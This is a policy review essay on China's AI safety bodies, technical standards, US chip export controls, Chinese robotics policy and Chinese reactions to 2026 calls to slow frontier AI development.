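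Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Chinese scientists spoke in favour of a counterpart at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and over the next few months rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up bodies that might take the role. Creating a network let the government avoid choosing between them.

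CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, although some of its members test models. In June 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, began with a budget of £50 million a year and now has more than 100 staff who test models and do research. CnAISDA's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues could not establish how CnAISDA was connected to the government. In a follow-up that October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported that an official from the state planning commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing. They judged that the association had so far taken little substantive action, and said that DeepSeek and other companies were missing from a second round of voluntary safety commitments. A reader disputed this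 in a comment on the article, saying that the "second round" was only a work plan and that DeepSeek had already reported on how it carried out the first. Because these descriptions of the document differ so much, DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that the company had lost interest.

CnAISDA has continued mostly as a convenor. China kept a lower profile at the February 2026 summit in India than it had in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In July CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier models and agreeing on standards. More than 70 people took part, including members of British and American delegations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Member institutions presented their own technical work there. Yao described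 his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a scheme for grading safety capability.

Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA's influence to come more through its members than through the association itself, and the leadership of a national standards group fits that prediction. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory and is one of CnAISDA's listed leaders, became the group's chair in 2026. Wei Kai, another of the listed leaders, is a vice-chair. *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

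The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, cites the Carnegie paper in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI. The memo takes the names of CnAISDA's leaders from the paper and quotes their warnings about superhuman AI. The leaders did give these warnings, but the memo omits the paper's main reservation, that the government probably backed CnAISDA largely to take part in global discussions. It also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, the month Carnegie published the paper, instead of February.

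### A framework on its way into standards

Concern about extreme risks will probably affect Chinese companies through technical standards, if it affects them at all. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examine the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an early stage of that process. The standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the framework on 15 September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. Universities, state laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it.

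The non-binding framework pairs nearly thirty risks with countermeasures. It goes well beyond the first version, from 2024, on open-weight models, jobs and catastrophic misuse. To keep AI from helping terrorists, it proposes leaving sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. On the dangers of open-weight models, it does little more than call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

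Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly a domestic plan, although it came with an official English translation and refers to China's international AI initiative. They note that the CAC launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have given it a global audience. Their strongest evidence is that within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI content, have since taken effect.

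Later events support them. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale, and ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. The committee's priorities for 2026 included security grading of AI applications. *AI Safety in China* reports that TC260 had replaced version 2.0 with a third version by late September 2026.

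It is less certain whether the standards will deal with catastrophic risks. Frontier risks are now well established in Chinese policy documents, but the requirements on companies cover them much less. Chinese guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention them only briefly, and a TC260 report on AI agents is mostly about data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the July conference in Shanghai, found that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and content. Leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Sheehan and Singer had expected content control to remain the top priority.

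### A reading that starts from infrastructure

Haiqing Yu thinks that studying regulations and how officials make them misses much of how China shapes AI. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) mentions Sheehan's description of Chinese regulation as "iterative" but takes a different approach. In Yu's account, the state provides electricity, data centres, chips and trained people, which Yu calls "infrastructural statecraft". Companies then compete within limits that the state sets, which Yu calls "managed pluralism". Provincial and city governments also compete, for talent and investment.

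Yu and Sheehan agree on more than this suggests. Sheehan also describes many voices operating within limits, with sociologists, journalists and Tencent all influencing CAC rules. They differ mainly in what they set out to explain. Sheehan's 2023 paper covers national documents that regulate AI or algorithms, and deliberately leaves out industrial policy and local rules. That scope is sensible for explaining why Chinese law requires a label on a synthetic video, but it is of little help in explaining why Chinese AI companies have the electricity and chips they do, or why so many new data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Yu's approach is better for those questions.

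## Assessing US–China competition, export controls and calls to slow AI

Carnegie's Washington authors also argue about whether the United States should sell China advanced chips, how seriously it should take Chinese robots, and whether the two countries could slow frontier AI. They draw on industry figures, Chinese commentary and conversations with Chinese experts. Most of their arguments include a forecast, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

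### The bet behind the 2022 chip rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell advanced AI chips to anyone in China. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) described a choice between immediately damaging China's capabilities with a ban and keeping leverage through continued sales. Those sales would keep China dependent on suppliers that Washington could cut off later.

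The argument for continued sales is that a ban might eventually help Chinese chip companies catch up by forcing them to work with one another. Chip designers, chip factories and the companies that build the factories' tools all improve by working together and trading feedback. Before 2022, most of China's advanced designers could use factories in Taiwan, and Chinese factories bought foreign tools whenever they could, so Chinese toolmakers struggled to get started.

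The administration tried to escape this trade-off by reaching further down the supply chain. It restricted chips (including those that foreign factories make with American technology), the machines for making them, and components for those machines, such as precision lasers and mirrors. It also barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping to produce advanced chips in China without a licence. Toolmakers had to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories, some of which need maintenance every couple of days. The administration bet that these extra losses would outweigh whatever Chinese companies gained by working together.

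Sheehan expected the effect to be "truly devastating" for one to three years, with China falling back on older chips. Over four to ten years he expected China to find other suppliers, perhaps mainly because foreign toolmakers would redesign their products without American parts. The American share of satellite exports had fallen from 73% to 25% in the decade after 1995, following similar restrictions. He thought the longer-term outcome was deeply uncertain, and that surviving Chinese companies might end up strong and beyond the reach of US controls.

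The first of these forecasts was too strong. Phillips-Robins (2025) reports in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, was only about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. China lagged much further behind in quantity. Public estimates for 2025 put American companies' chip production, adjusted for performance, at no less than twenty times that of Chinese companies.

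### DeepSeek and the H200

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as the one OpenAI had released the previous September. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for less than $6 million on about 2,000 chips, whereas Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) cautioned that the figure almost certainly left out the cost of data centres, chips and staff. But they accepted that DeepSeek had been unusually efficient, and Sheehan thought export controls were a likely cause because they had forced Chinese companies to make do with less computing power.

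That could suggest the controls had backfired. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow in Carnegie's technology programme, replied that DeepSeek had discredited only the most optimistic theory, that controls could stop China from training any highly capable model. It had not discredited the more modest theory that they slow the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces. Serving a model to billions of people takes far more chips than training one, and DeepSeek's own chief executive had called access to computing power his main obstacle. The company had also bought most of its chips while that was still legal, because the controls had little effect until October 2023.

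This is a reasonable defence, but the modest theory is hard to refute, because any Chinese success is compatible with China having been slowed. Testing it requires figures on how much computing power Chinese companies have and how much more they would have without the controls.

Winter-Levy did not expect the Trump administration to respond to a Chinese breakthrough by selling China better chips. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then also a fellow in the technology programme, argued that the number of chips sold mattered much more than the model. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would probably buy more than two million in a year if it could. That would cut the American advantage in installed computing power from over ten times to between 1.2 and 5 times.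 A couple of hundred thousand chips would reduce the advantage far less, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies already smuggled in or used remotely in countries such as Malaysia.

Phillips-Robins thought Washington might well approve sales slowly, as it had in the Gulf. Trump had promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates deals for millions of chips, but six months later officials had approved just 35,000. Phillips-Robins was more worried that Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which Washington had asked to give up sales to China for the sake of shared security, might now wonder why they should.

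He correctly predicted that few chips would reach China but underestimated how much Beijing would do to stop them. He expected "friction" from the Chinese government but thought many companies would win its approval. Brookings reports that Washington cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought an H200 by mid-May 2026 because Beijing kept objecting.

### Delay or self-reliance

The case for tighter controls starts from how far Chinese chipmakers lag behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the total AI computing power Huawei produces at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If these estimates are right, China is far from self-reliance and will feel the shortage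 more as its demand grows.

Delay is also worth more if AI is about to speed up its own development. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this view to Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls. They think models may soon build their own successors, leaving the United States only a short time to use its lead in computing power.

Critics doubt that the US lead will last. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and proposes pairing targeted restrictions with domestic investment. *Export Controls*, also from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls have led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency. The Asia Society's more mixed assessment finds that the controls impose measurable costs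 and that Chinese companies have not fully got around them at the frontier. But it also finds that these companies now adapt to the controls routinely, so further tightening would achieve less.

Rhodium Group's scenarios help show what the disagreement depends on. They compare computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including capacity rented abroad.

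| US advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls leave the United States further ahead than looser ones, whether Chinese chip output grows quickly or slowly. Critics would reply that tight controls themselves encourage quick growth. If they are entirely right, and output grows quickly under tight controls but slowly under looser ones, the American advantage in 2030 is about five times under either policy. Tight controls would still give the United States a bigger lead before then, twelve times instead of seven in 2027, but China would finish the decade with a stronger chip industry.

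The evidence on whether controls speed up Chinese production is mixed. Phillips-Robins points out that China's drive for self-reliance long predates the limits on AI chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also suggests that selling China more chips won't end that drive, though Beijing may have learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is a better guide. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly lobbying their government for Nvidia's H200s in late 2025, so they probably didn't see Huawei's chips as a full substitute. If such companies began to choose Huawei when they could buy Nvidia, or if Chinese factories raised their output with Chinese tools, Sheehan's long-term worry would look justified. For now, the evidence that the controls cause delay is much stronger than the evidence that they will preserve or destroy the American lead.

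### Beijing's plans for robots

China could also try to lead in a kind of AI that depends more on manufacturing. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) examines China's policies on machines that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act on the physical world. The category includes drones, self-driving cars, factory arms and humanoid robots, but not humanoids that can only wave at visitors.

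Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer connect the policy to Xi Jinping's view of the economy. According to a party research institute, the 2008 financial crisis showed the danger of relying too much on finance and digital platforms. Xi has since called for digital technology to serve the "real economy" of goods and essential services. DeepSeek's success suggested that Chinese AI was ready to do so, at a time when property and consumer spending were weak and the population was starting to shrink.

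They identify five goals: faster growth, care and labour for an ageing society, a stronger military, foreign dependence on Chinese machines, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Some Chinese scientists think AI must learn from the physical world to reach AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues that language models laid the foundation but that only embodied systems will reproduce the full range of human abilities.

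The central government sets the direction and lets local governments experiment, as it did with the special economic zones of the 1980s. The March 2025 Government Work Report named embodied AI as an industry of the future, and the party's Central Committee later recommended it for the next five-year plan. Local governments are building on the companies already in their areas. The city of Beijing favours specialised chips, Shanghai core hardware such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang humanoids, and Hubei smart vehicles. Beijing's city government has set up a fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) over fifteen years for AI and robotics. Shanghai's embodied AI fund started with 560 million yuan ($77 million).

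This approach can waste a lot of money. Provinces competing to build electric vehicles created huge overcapacity along with a world-leading industry, and many local governments now have heavy debts. The robots also need advanced AI chips, which China lacks, and precise force sensors, which it mostly imports from the West. Factories could supply plenty of training data, but developers often can't get it. Commercial demand was still small in 2025, when UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, won an order worth about $35 million. *Embodied AI*, a later study by MERICS, a German think tank on China, also found that the humanoid industry depended on Nvidia's chips and software but was quickly moving its hardware supply chain to China.

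Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer show convincingly that embodied AI is a national priority. This doesn't prove their further claim that Beijing believes "true AI dominance" will come from it, since a government can back robots heavily without expecting them to decide the AI race. Their evidence for the AGI goal comes from Zhang and a research body under the industry ministry, and their evidence for the military goal comes from an army newspaper. The leadership's own statements were more balanced. The work report listed embodied AI next to quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G, and Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 speech mentioned it alongside language models.

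Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe exports more as a plan than as an existing trade. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to share practical applications with other countries, and could later use it to spread robots. Carnegie China's Southeast Asian scholars make it well placed to study how the region receives Chinese AI, but this has not been a prominent part of its work.

In November 2026 the US tightened its chip rules for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Rhodium Group says the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

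### Chinese reactions to pacing

Export controls became part of the argument about AI safety in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier AI development for the sake of safety. He wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs.

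China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that the criticism was mostly about how Amodei had described China. Earlier calls for a slowdown, from Sam Altman of OpenAI and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, had drawn some Chinese media coverage but no official statement. Sheehan and Zhuang write that Chinese officials will always respond to an attack on the Communist Party before a policy proposal that comes with it.

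Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism outside government, but not outright rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing AI development as one response.

The explanation of the official reaction is persuasive. The comparison with the summer is useful evidence for it, and the editorials are publicly available. The explanation also fits well with *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* article in which Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides of the American debate want to contain China.

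The evidence on the wider community is thinner. Much of the business coverage reported what American executives said and described the different camps. This suggests Chinese editors felt free to treat pacing as an open debate, but an accurate report of Altman's position reveals little about what Chinese engineers or officials think. The conversations are more direct evidence, but readers can't check what unnamed people said or how typical they are. Those who discuss AI safety with American researchers probably care more about it than their colleagues do, though they may also say things in private that they would avoid in public. The conversations are good enough evidence that some influential people are interested in pacing, but not of how many.

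Other evidence from the same weeks is mixed. Three days before the article came out, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan described this as the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative outlet, but the journal did not call for a slowdown. On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that other senior advisers took the same view.

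That is closer to rejection than to scepticism. Gao had co-written the 2021 warning about self-improving AI, so Chinese experts can evidently take the danger seriously and still oppose slowing down. Some may also trust the state to cope. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

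The distinction matters because the journalist Derek Thompson often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). Sheehan and Zhuang give some reason to doubt that China's position is fixed. Scott Singer had said in September that Beijing "has rejected the idea of slowing down", but he also thought it might reconsider if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Neither piece shows that China would agree to slow down if the United States asked.

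### AI safety in parallel

In May 2026, Singer (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments to start talking about AI at that month's Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, writing that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024. After the summit, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggested how to use it.

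Sheehan thinks binding agreements between the US and China are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information that helps both. They could share warnings of new threats and ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of those methods might also help to build the dangerous capability, so he would share only techniques that clearly favour safety. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

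The other aim is for each side to know what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. Sheehan argues that technical discussions often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. The discussions can't guarantee that it will act, and he does not ask the Americans to trust Chinese promises.

He also rules out loosening export controls in return for more Chinese safety work. He thinks China would do the work half-heartedly and that the United States should walk away from such an offer. This keeps the talks clear of the hardest dispute between the two countries, but Chinese officials may not see the subjects as separate. A column in the Jewish World Review that draws on Sheehan's argument says the real difficulty is persuading them that AI safety is not just a way to hold China back.

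The approach is weakest if competition itself makes companies cut corners. Two governments could share all their tests, understand each other perfectly and still race, because neither wants to stop while the other continues. Each would also suffer only part of the harm from a disaster that crossed borders, so national self-interest might not make either cautious enough. Sheehan concedes that his plan "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and treats it as a starting point.

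*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither agreed to slow anything down. In November Trump said the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". China's short record of that meeting adds little detail.

### What a slowdown would require

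*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) examined the more ambitious option three days after Amodei's essay. In it, Anton Leicht set out three steps. AI companies would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be the models' capabilities, the computing power they use, or the share of resources that goes to new systems instead of existing ones. They would then need a way to check compliance, such as independent evaluators inside each company with access to unreleased models and internal messages. Finally, the US government would have to support the plan, remove legal barriers to cooperation, bind any company that refused to join, and eventually extend the arrangement abroad.

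Leicht acknowledged several obstacles. Trump was not interested, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating, and if one major developer refused to join, the risk could be almost as high as before. Singer added that verification science is still young, so it isn't clear what an inspector could prove.

China may be a bigger difficulty than the order of these steps implies. Leicht would bring in other countries after Washington had backed the plan, but fear of China is one of the main reasons American politicians give for refusing. Qi reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. China might therefore have to make some commitment before Washington does, or at least at the same time.

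Amodei proposes widening the American lead with tighter chip controls so that the United States can safely slow down alone. Judging by Rhodium Group's figures, strict enforcement could widen the lead in computing power for a few years. But the controls also give Beijing its best reason to see a slowdown as a way to contain China, which makes it harder to persuade China to join.
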